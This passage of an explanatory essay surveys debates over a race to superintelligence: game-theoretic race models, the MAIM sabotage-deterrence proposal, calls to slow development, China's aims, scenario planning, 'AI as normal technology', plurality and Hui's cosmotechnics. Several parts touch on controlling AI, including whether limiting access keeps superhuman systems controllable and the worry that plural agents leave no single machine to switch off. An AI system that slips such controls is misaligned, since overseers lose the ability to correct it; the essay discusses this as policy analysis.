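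An invented game shows how much the decision to race depends on what the follower gets. Two equally strong powers compete for a prize of 100 points, and each chooses either to be careful or to race. If both are careful, there are no accidents and each has an even chance of leading. If only one races, it is certain to lead, but there is a 20 per cent chance of an accident that leaves both with nothing. If both race, each again has an even chance of leading, but the chance of an accident rises to 30 per cent.

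| Choices | Leader takes 100, follower 0 | Leader takes 55, follower 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 50 each | 50 each |
| One races | 80 for the racer, 0 for the other | 44 for the racer, 36 for the other |
| Both race | 35 each | 35 each |

When the leader takes everything, a power does better to race whether its rival is careful (80 against 50) or races (35 against 0). Both therefore race and get 35, although both could have had 50 by being careful. When the leader takes only 55 and the accident risks stay the same, a power does better to be careful whether its rival is careful (50 against 44) or races (36 against 35).

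More generally, let the leader take L points and the follower 100 − L. Racing is the better choice against a careful rival if 0.8L is more than 50, so L must be above 62.5. Against a rival that is also racing, it is the better choice if 35 is more than 0.8(100 − L), so L must be above 56.25. Between those two values, each power should do whatever it expects the other to do. Inspections would help most in this range, since each would choose to be careful if it could see that the other was. Above 62.5, each would want to race even with proof that the other was being careful. A binding promise to share the gains, like the one MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, would help there by lowering L.

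Danger alone won't stop the two sides from racing in the first game. If the chance of an accident when both race were 90 per cent instead of 30, each would expect only 5 points, but that is still better than the 0 it would get by being careful alone. This result depends on treating defeat by a foreign power as exactly as bad as an accident that might kill everyone. A government that thinks extinction is much worse than defeat is playing something closer to the other game.

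*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI in which teams choose how much care to take. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

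If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or complete safety if the formula gives 1 or more. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. If enmity between the two teams drops to 0.5, the chance falls to zero.

In the model, if those two bitter rivals know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 per cent to about 67 per cent, because a leader with a rival close behind skimps on safety to stay ahead. Spying on a competitor's progress might therefore make a race more dangerous, although inspecting its safety measures could be reassuring. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can hinder trust. Racing tends to increase secrecy anyway, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that this makes it harder for the public to debate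 the risks.

People don't always respond to danger by slowing down. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose the fast, unsafe option even in the version where their personal risk could reach 90 per cent. Governments have much more to lose than players in a laboratory, but they also have more reason to fear falling behind.

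### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that a race for superintelligence would provoke attacks before anyone won it. They therefore reject an American "Manhattan Project", which China would almost certainly notice and have strong reason to stop. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because nobody could be sure that the others were complying.

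They propose a deterrence system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each power watches the other's AI projects. If it sees a bid for dominance, it issues warnings and then sabotages the project, starting with covert interference in training runs and escalating if necessary to cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Since each side expects this, neither makes the attempt. The name echoes the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, but the threat is to disable a project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Their clearest example of a trigger is a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without people.

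Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, object that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having it sabotaged. Suppose that in the first race game one power is careful and the other races alone, expecting 80 points. If sabotage puts both back to 50, the racer has nothing to lose by trying. If sabotage also costs the racer 20 points, it ends up with 30 when the sabotage works and 80 when it doesn't. Racing is then worse than a certain 50 only if sabotage works more than 60 per cent of the time. To deter racing, then, sabotage must leave the racer worse off than if it hadn't raced, and it must work reliably.

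Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could help even against a determined racer. Protecting data centres and secrets would take money and time away from the racer's research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They may be right, but the state threatened by the racer would then have to choose between backing down and striking harder.

A state might not be able to strike a rival's AI project hard enough. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by one of the RAND critics, argues that the threat is not credible because neither country has adequate means of carrying it out short of nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think sabotage would become harder as projects became better protected, until missiles were the only option left, a situation they consider dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*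 (2025) describes another difficulty, which is that AI companies would have to keep out terrorists and criminals while leaving their systems open enough for a rival state to see what they were doing and interfere.

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that states could see enough of each other's AI progress for deterrence to work. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may leave no visible trace. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials were surprised by how much it had achieved with limited hardware. American analysts might also overestimate China, seeing it stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service and concluding that it was close to superintelligence. Each side might then strike early, for fear that the other was about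 to strike.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor intelligence about rivals would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, but a government that has publicly promised to sabotage its rival would be under more pressure to act on a false alarm. Their plan is more attractive for the inspections and regular talks that they hope deterrence would push states to accept, because these would be useful even to governments that never intended to bomb a data centre.

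### The same belief as a reason to slow down

If an intelligence explosion is near and nobody knows how to control it, the obvious conclusion is to delay it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Lindsay quotes, wants an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs. In 2026, some of the people building AI systems moved closer to his position.

In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. ANI's report *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists his three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, and Musk wrote "Dario is right".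 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Amodei had not necessarily abandoned his earlier plan, since companies in democratic countries could slow down together and still try to stay ahead of China. Global cooperation is harder to reconcile with keeping chips from China, one of the countries that would have to cooperate. In another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a tree so slow that he needs a whole day to say hello.

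The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models what a common pace would achieve for three companies moving from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to serve their joint interests, they take 69 months and the risk falls to about 4 per cent. The 18 months and 75 per cent come from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, so these figures are not forecasts. The result also depends on safety research continuing during the delay and making every later system less dangerous. If that research taught people little, going slowly might only expose them to danger for longer.

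A more useful result is that one company slowing down achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. When one company slows to the common pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but contains no penalties and no limit on speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

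Gan also finds that companies would slow to the common pace if they all published their discoveries at once, because none of them could get ahead. But publication would help foreign competitors, so an American government worried about China would probably oppose it.

After President Trump met President Xi in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments planned another exchange by November. Such a channel could stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, which would reduce one of the dangers Arnold describes, but it doesn't limit what either side may build. Trump said the same weekend that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News's *Trump and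 Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026).

### Is China racing for superintelligence?

Beijing's statement on the talks used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The name hints at a larger disagreement. Americans who favour a race usually assume that China is in one.

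Some Chinese companies say they are pursuing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said in interviews that his aim is general intelligence. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described it as a stage on the way to superintelligence, which he called the ultimate goal. Arnold adds that the Chinese government, like the American one, has mostly encouraged fast development, with few limits on the most advanced models.

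The Chinese government's plans point more towards using AI than towards reaching superintelligence. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set targets for adoption, including using AI devices and agents across 70 per cent of the economy and society by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Chinese companies were also spending less than American ones. Early in 2025, Alibaba announced about $53 billion for AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, while Amazon alone planned to spend about $100 billion that year. But American export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, so their lower spending may reflect those limits more than their ambitions.

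Most likely, some Chinese companies are racing while the state has put more weight on adoption. The state could change its priorities quickly, and an American crash programme would give it good reason to. Whether China races therefore depends partly on American policy.

### Planning for eight worlds

Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the government, think Washington shouldn't plan for only one AI future. In their Foreign Affairs essay, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they describe eight possible worlds, based on two answers to each of three questions: whether AI progress will lead to superintelligence or level off with systems that are brilliant at some tasks and poor at others, whether breakthroughs will be easy to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier.

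| World | Superintelligence? | Catching up | Is China racing? | What they advise the United States to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Consider a Manhattan Project; tighten export controls; try for mutual restraint |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | Protect the lead and go slowly enough for safety |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Race defensively and prepare for attacks that use AI |
| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | Consider holding back, or use a brief lead to build defences |
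| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Fund research steadily and spread AI at home and abroad |
| 6 | No | Hard | No | Concentrate on safety and widely shared gains |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | Spread American systems faster than China spreads its own |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | Make American and allied systems the default |

They would choose the most likely world as a base case and then ask how each policy would perform in the others, especially the most dangerous ones. They favour policies that work in several worlds or that a government can reverse. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs of change, for example by tracking how quickly rivals copy new abilities.

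A Manhattan Project does badly on this test. Sullivan and Feldman would consider one only in World 1, which would have a one in eight chance if the three questions were independent and each had even odds. In World 2, the project might also provoke China into racing, which would bring about World 1. Better security for AI models looks much more robust, because it would be useful in nearly every world where catching up is hard and would still gain some time in the others.

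In every world, they assume that the first goal is to preserve American advantage, so the exercise tests different ways of leading more than it tests whether to lead. They also leave out the question that matters most to Tegmark, whether anyone could control a superintelligence, and suggest adding it later if superintelligence comes within reach. But governments would have to negotiate limits well before then, and the case for a Manhattan Project in World 1 fails if the winner can't control what it builds.

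### The Antichrist as an argument against world government

In September and October 2025, the investor Peter Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the deceiver who, in Christian tradition, rules before the end of the world. Thiel argued that a modern Antichrist would come to power by talking constantly about catastrophe. He said that people frightened by nuclear war, climate change or AI would accept a world government that promised peace and safety, and that this government would become a tyranny that stopped science. Lindsay reports that Thiel named Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as candidates for the role of Antichrist.

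Thiel also used the biblical idea of the *katechon*, a force that holds back the end, which the German jurist Carl Schmitt had brought into political theory. Yudkowsky's supporters might see a global moratorium as preventing disaster, but in Lindsay's account, Thiel sees the moratorium itself as the disaster, which strong states competing with AI hold back. In *On the Recurrence of Neoreactionaries*, Yuk Hui (2025) finds a similar concern in Thiel's earlier writing. According to Hui, Thiel traced the West's vulnerability to the Enlightenment and asked how the West could preserve itself. To Hui, this echoes Schmitt's attacks on liberal democracy.

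Theology aside, Thiel has a serious point. An authority able to stop AI research everywhere would need to know what every large data centre was doing and be able to shut it down, and a government could abuse those powers. But countries have agreed on nuclear inspections without forming a world government, and a treaty on large training runs could be similarly narrow. The competing states he prefers would also have reasons to use AI for surveillance. His argument is also very hard to test, because the more convincing a warning is, the better it fits his description of the Antichrist's method.

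His fear of a single world power should also make him wary of the race. Political theorists of AI use the word singleton for a world order with one decision-making body at the top. A treaty organisation could grow into a singleton, but a country that won a decisive strategic advantage could become one within months, without any other country's agreement.

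## Is AI better understood as many systems spreading slowly through society?

A race for superintelligence makes sense only if it has a finish line, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that it does. A May 2025 essay in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, contrasts artificial general intelligence with the atomic bomb. The bomb's explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb affected the war at once. If an AI system met some definition of general intelligence, people would still argue about whether it qualified, and it would change little until they found uses for it. On this view, a country gains more from using AI well than from building the best model a few months before anyone else.

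In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) use "normal" for technologies like electricity and the internet, so a normal technology can transform the world. They use the phrase to describe AI today, to predict its foreseeable future, and to recommend treating it as a tool that people can and should control.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

The essay distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building applications and adopting those applications, which happen at different speeds. Later versions divide adoption into an early stage, when people try the products, and a much slower one, when organisations change to suit them. In the conference lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) illustrates the stages with factories and programming.

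| Stage | Electricity in factories | AI in programming |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Scientists discover the principles of electromagnetism | Companies train better language models |
| Products | Engineers build electrical machines | Companies build coding agents |
| Early adoption | Owners put electric power where the steam engine was | Programmers learn which ways of using agents work |
| Adaptation | Owners rearrange the factory around the assembly line | Unknown, but perhaps each team gets software made only for it |

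A steam engine drove a whole factory through belts and gears, and owners who only replaced it with an electric motor gained little. They benefited from electricity once they realized they could bring power to any part of the building and arrange the machines in the order of the work. They also had to change how they trained and hired people, and the whole process took 40 years. Narayanan expects adaptation to AI to take decades too, and thinks it hasn't really started even in programming.

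Better models can't do much to shorten this last stage, because most of the obstacles are outside the models. A new medical treatment often needs trials that involve thousands of people and last 10 to 15 years. In software, Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging are perhaps a third of the work, and the rest is deciding what to build and answering for it afterwards. If he is right, even instant coding would make the whole job only 1.5 times as fast.

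Some of the delay does come from the models. Suppose an agent completes 70 per cent of its tasks. A company can hand those tasks over if they are always the same ones, but if the agent fails at random, somebody has to check everything. Narayanan's team found that none of the agent benchmarks it examined distinguished between these cases. When the team measured reliability separately, it found an improvement of only 5 or 10 percentage points across models released over about two years, while accuracy had risen sharply.

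### How fast AI is spreading

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that having access to a tool isn't the same as using it. They are replying to people who think AI is spreading at record speed, who often mention that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. ChatGPT apparently needed another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that "think" before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was 11 per cent in 2023 and 12 per cent in 2024.

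More recent surveys are mixed. The share of American firms that tell the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in August 2026. At that rate it would take another eight years to reach 70 per cent. Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of those with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

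Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this pattern if adaptation is the slow stage. But the pattern doesn't show that adaptation will take decades, since profits could lag behind adoption by only a year or two. These surveys also reveal little about how heavily AI is used, because "using AI" can mean drafting the odd email or running a warehouse.

Narayanan and Kapoor used to blame the feeling that AI is arriving so fast on a cognitive bias, in which people think whatever change they are living through is the biggest yet. They now say they were wrong, and that the feeling comes from how AI is released. People came to the internet gradually in the 1990s, as computers got cheaper, whereas a new AI feature reaches everyone on the same day and everyone has to decide whether to use it. They still think these simultaneous releases have made diffusion only slightly faster.

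### Fast inside, slow outside

None of this rules out an intelligence explosion. Recursive self-improvement only requires a few AI companies to adopt their own products, even if banks and hospitals don't, and those companies have expert users and strong incentives to reorganise. METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before is compatible with a country where nearly four in five firms don't use AI. The essay *AI is not normal technology* similarly objects that gradual effects at first don't imply that AI will go on behaving like earlier technologies.

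In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system. They also thought the field was nowhere close to self-improvement, but added that achieving it would make their thesis more likely to be wrong.

By July 2026 Narayanan had shifted his position somewhat, describing recursive self-improvement as achievable in the laboratory and claiming that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity of that kind. But he still denies that such a breakthrough would automatically bring humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, or superintelligence. For example, a company might have a model generate thousands of small changes to its own design, then keep the ones that score better. That could make AI much faster and cheaper, because speed and cost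 are easy to measure, but it might do little for creativity, which nobody knows how to test properly.

This is a good reply to the claim that superintelligence must follow as soon as AI builds its successor. Tadepalli's model of research automation supports the distinction, since it requires high returns in both efficiency and capability. But the outside obstacles Narayanan describes protect some parts of life much better than others. A drug trial takes years however clever its designer is, while a program that breaks into computers needs no trial. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adapt.

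Their framework is also hard to test, because slow change over decades is consistent with almost anything that happens in the next year. Narayanan has offered at least one earlier test. According to a comment in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. In his July lecture, he still thought an agent could be only two of these at once: general-purpose, automated and suitable for high-stakes work.

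### Resilience instead of restriction

If harm comes mostly from how people use AI, there are many places to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They add that resilience suits a technology whose social effects are hard to foresee. For example, many people expected AI to be used to manipulate elections, which Narayanan and Kapoor say hasn't happened, while few expected chatbots to become companions.

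The main alternative is nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that this worked tolerably well for nuclear weapons because they need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent barrier, since the basic techniques are public and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. A government serious about nonproliferation would have to license models and restrict free downloads, and these restrictions would probably grow as AI improved.

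They would rather governments screen orders for synthetic DNA, use AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, and pay people who report software flaws. They point out that programs far better than any person at finding certain software flaws have been freely available for years. These programs made software safer because defenders could use them too and had better access to the systems they were testing.

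The journalist Derek Thompson accepts their economic argument but not this one. He thinks AI is abnormal because some of its dangers surprise even its developers, and that this justifies stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

Resilience has another weakness by Narayanan and Kapoor's own theory, because defences have to spread through the same slow institutions as everything else. A hospital that takes ten years to reorganise around AI may also take years to replace its vulnerable computers, while an attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that hospitals and schools are at real risk, that the American government is bad at this kind of coordination, and that tests before release could give defenders more time. They treat a delay of a few months as a small gain, but it could be a large one if hospitals used it to fix the worst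 flaws.

### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) defines "strong AGI" as systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper, and that learn and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds strong AGI, and that strong AGI would be far from normal if it arrived in the next decade.

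That agreement covers less than it seems to, because strong AGI is more or less defined as AI with abnormal effects. The two sides disagree about whether it is coming. In the statement, the three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. They expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can develop strong AGI in a laboratory alone, because it would have to learn from long use in the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

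Their shared forecasts for the next few years are more informative. They all think AI could beat human experts on nearly every existing benchmark by 2027 or 2028, but they also wouldn't be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. So neither high benchmark scores nor failures at simple tasks can settle their disagreement. They said they were working on measurements that could settle it.

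They also agree on much of the policy. They want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and government experts who can follow what companies are doing, and they don't want current AI to control critical systems. They think a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one. These measures easily pass the break-even test, since people who put very different odds on an explosion all consider them worthwhile.

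Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree with *AI 2027* about safety. They believe people can keep AI under control even if they never solve alignment, by limiting its access and permissions. *AI 2027* argues that such limits will work for weaker systems but fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

### AI as a social technology

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans object to thinking of AI as an agent. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Science, March 2025), they class large models with markets, bureaucracies and the printing press. They argue, as *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) summarises it, that such models condense and reorganise what people have already written or made, and return an imperfect version of it.

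A market price similarly condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know about the supply of wheat into one number, which a baker can use without meeting any of them. An official form condenses a person's life into a few boxes, so that a clerk can deal with thousands of cases. Both leave a lot out. It makes sense to ask who gains from the price of wheat and what it leaves out, but not when it will become cleverer than people. Farrell and colleagues would ask the same questions about AI, such as who will pay writers to produce more if a model depends on their work.

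The comparison is least convincing where AI finds something that wasn't in the human record. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move that it estimated a human would make one time in 10,000. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* notes that the move came from games the program had played against itself, not from imitating people. Companies now also train language models by trial and error, so these models can do more than condense what people have written. Unlike a printing press, AI agents can also write and run programs.

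Even where it fits, the comparison isn't especially reassuring. Markets and bureaucracies have done a lot of harm without wanting anything.

### Plurality

In 2016 Audrey Tang, Taiwan's new digital minister, wrote a job description as a poem, answering the slogan "the singularity is near" with "the Plurality is here". Tang and the economist Glen Weyl, with many volunteers, later wrote a book called *Plurality* (2024). They use the word for technology that helps people cooperate across social differences without erasing them. They offer it as an alternative to both the hope that AI will run society for us and the libertarian hope that computing will free individuals from society.

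One of the tools they describe is Polis, a program for consulting large numbers of people. Anyone can submit a short statement, and the others vote to agree, disagree or pass. Participants can't reply to one another, so someone who dislikes a statement has to vote against it or write a better one. The program then sorts people into groups that tend to vote alike and looks for statements that every group supports. It scores each statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees with it.

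Suppose 1,000 people discuss a taxi app, and the program finds one group of 800 and another of 200. The numbers here are invented.

| Statement | Large group | Small group | Everyone | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city should ban the app | 90% agree | 10% agree | 74% agree | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| All drivers should insure their passengers | 70% agree | 65% agree | 69% agree | 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.46 |

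A simple majority vote would put the ban first, while Polis puts insurance far ahead. (For each group, the program actually uses the number who agree plus one, divided by the number who voted plus two, so that a statement only two people have seen can't get a perfect score.) People then try to write statements that appeal to the other side, because only those score well.

Taiwan used Polis in 2015 to discuss how to regulate Uber. Participants split for and against the company, but both sides supported points such as passenger insurance, and the government drew on these when it wrote new rules. The method has limits. The groups depend on who takes part, a small group can block a proposal that nearly everyone else wants, and the statements that all groups accept may be too bland to settle much. Officials can also ignore the result.

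Plurality is more a programme than a forecast. It doesn't show that an intelligence explosion won't happen, and a consultation that takes weeks would struggle to keep up with one. But plurality gives engineers a goal other than building a mind that surpasses people, and they can pursue that goal whether or not anyone expects such a mind.

### Many machines instead of one

Advanced AI could consist of many systems and still spread quickly. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed that it might take the form of "comprehensive AI services". Each service would do a limited task with limited time and resources. Some would do parts of AI research, so one might propose designs, another train them and a third test the results. Better services would help develop others faster. This would be recursive self-improvement, although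 no single system would rewrite itself or have plans of its own.

Drexler's picture has held up only in part. A single large model can now translate, write programs and discuss the law, so AI is less like a catalogue of specialised services than he suggested. But companies do run many copies of the same model, each with its own job. His hope that AI would be used only for limited tasks is in more doubt, because companies are building agents that can manage a long project unsupervised, and customers will pay for them.

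In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that general intelligence could first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. One agent might find data, another analyse it, and a third hire other agents for whatever was missing. Testing each model separately for safety would miss what the group could do. The paper proposes that agents deal with one another in controlled markets, where people can check records, track reputations and cut off agents that misbehave.

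Evans, who co-wrote the Science article, goes further in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), written with Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas. The paper argues that an explosion would look like a growing society of people and machines, not a single mind. If that is right, evidence that AI is plural is not evidence against an explosion. But plurality changes what people should watch for and makes it less likely that there will be one machine to align or switch off.

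Joel Leibo and colleagues also think AI should be plural in its values. In a 2025 paper they describe progress as the sewing of a "patchy, and polychrome quilt". They reject the assumption that reasonable people would agree on one ethics if they talked for long enough. They argue that developers should expect disagreement to last, fit AI to its setting, let communities adapt it and keep revising it, while several overlapping authorities share control. An AI that moderates a religious forum could follow different rules from one that moderates a comedy site. This approach suits disputes about manners, politics and faith, but it is much less useful against dangers that cross communities, since a rule against helping people make biological weapons achieves little if only some communities adopt it.

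## Could different societies develop different kinds of technology?

Yuk Hui thinks societies with different ideas about the universe and about how to live could develop different technologies. He wants this variety, which would go deeper than what developers could achieve by fitting one AI model to the rules of many communities. In his view, people see the singularity as everyone's future only because one society's technology has spread across the world.

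### The argument in four steps

Hui makes his case across several books and essays. In outline, it runs like this:

1. People always make and use tools within some view of the cosmos and of how they ought to live.
2. Modernisation spread Europe's version of this union and placed every society on a single time line, on which some are ahead and others behind.
3. The singularity is the point where that line is supposed to end.
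4. Anyone who wants a different future therefore has to ask again what technology is, and has to start from other traditions of thought.

Hui (2017), in *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics*, defines cosmotechnics as "the unification of the cosmos and the moral through technical activities". He sees some truth in two opposing claims. The first is that technology is universal, because all human beings use tools to extend their bodies and memories. The second is that there are many kinds of technology, because each society's picture of the cosmos enables some technologies and limits others.

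*Machine and Sovereignty* (Hui, 2024) reconciles them using the work of the French anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan. Every civilisation that has wheels has round ones, and Leroi-Gourhan called this sort of regularity a technical tendency. But the Inuit use different knives to cut up whales and caribou, and Japanese knives are different again. He called these local results technical facts, and thought they depended on custom as well as materials. For example, he traced the bowl of one Japanese spoon to the shells people once tied to a handle. Hui argues that cosmology also shapes technical facts.

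Cultural variety in technology is more plausible for spoons than for aeroplanes, because almost any shallow bowl will hold soup but very few shapes will keep 200 people in the air. Even if Hui is right in general, the room for variety depends on how tightly physics and mathematics constrain the task.

The second step starts from Hui's definition of modernisation, given in Afterall's *On the Persistence of the Non-Modern*, as the spread of ways of knowing that emerged in modern Europe. Much of that spread depended on European ships and weapons. East Asian countries had to import Western technology or be too weak to resist colonisation, and Japan imported it so successfully that it defeated Russia in 1905. Hui (2019) grants in *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?* that modernisation let the whole world enjoy modern science. But it also made every society measure its progress against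 Europe's. China's rise hasn't changed this. Hui observes in an interview, *Philosophy of Technology in China* (Lovink, 2017), that China is on "the same technological time-axis as the West".

The third step connects this line with the singularity, which Hui sees as an apocalyptic end. The fourth draws on physics, where velocity includes direction as well as speed, so a car that turns a corner at a steady 30 miles an hour is accelerating. Hui suggests that societies could "accelerate" technology in this sense, by changing its direction instead of increasing its speed.

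The second step is the best supported. The third is much weaker as an argument about what will happen. Good doesn't mention Europe, progress or the end of history when he reasons about machines that design better machines, and if software can do AI research well enough to set off an intelligence explosion, it can presumably do so in Shenzhen or São Paulo. Hui gives no reason to think this loop of self-improvement would fail. His argument is about the singularity frame, and he tries to explain why so many people see the singularity as the only destination and why they want to get there.

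### The butcher's knife

Hui developed the idea of cosmotechnics in *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016), a reply to an essay on technology by the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. Hui thought Heidegger had allowed for only two kinds of technology, the crafts of ancient Greece and the modern technology that treats everything as a resource. He used China to test whether there were others.

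Hui's account depends on two Chinese terms. Dao means "way", and he uses it for the order by which all things move and change. Qi means a tool or utensil, and is a different word from the qi (or ch'i) that means energy in Chinese medicine. He argues that Chinese thinkers repeatedly tried to unite dao and qi, so that using a tool well was part of living by the order of heaven and earth.

He illustrates this with a story from the *Zhuangzi*, a classic of Daoism. A bad butcher hacks through bone and needs a new knife every month, while a good one cuts through tendons and needs one every year. The butcher Pao Ding has used the same knife for nineteen years, and it still looks freshly sharpened, because he has learned where the gaps in an ox are and slides the blade into them. When he comes to a difficult place, he slows down and feels his way. After watching him work, the duke says that he himself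 has now learned how to live.

The butcher Pao Ding doesn't look for a better knife. His knife lasts because he respects the structure of the animal and cuts between the bones. Hui takes the story to mean that better tools or skill can't perfect a technique without dao. But butchers elsewhere who know anatomy also cut between the bones, so the story is better evidence of a Chinese way of thinking about skill than of a Chinese kind of technology. Hui himself warns that it is only one example from antiquity and not yet a programme.

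In *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots*, an interview with Gardels in the magazine Noema, Hui applied the contrast between Western and Daoist thought to AI. In his account, Western philosophers looked for a fixed essence or a final truth, and so could imagine knowledge progressing towards an end. Daoists thought it senseless to ask for an endpoint, since there is always something beyond it. Hui therefore opposed what he called a "quintessentially Western singularity", which he associated with Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, and wanted the future to have many starting points.

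Hui also thinks calculation has limits. A note in *Machine and Sovereignty* describes the "nonrational" as something people can't know but that is essential to a spiritual life. He draws on a disagreement between Immanuel Kant, who held that people can know things only as they appear, and the twentieth-century Chinese philosopher Mou Zongsan, who thought people could cultivate a more direct insight into reality. If such a limit exists, AI may never be able to tell people how to live. But it could still write better AI software, so the limit wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion.

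### A plan for difference

Hui calls the existence of several technological traditions technodiversity. Kunstkritikk's *Planetary Thinking* explains that he means recovering forgotten techniques and finding new ways to deal with technology, based on different purposes and experiences of the world. A wider choice of gadgets doesn't count, so a shop with 400 kinds of phone might have no technodiversity if every phone runs on one of two operating systems and every app competes for the user's attention.

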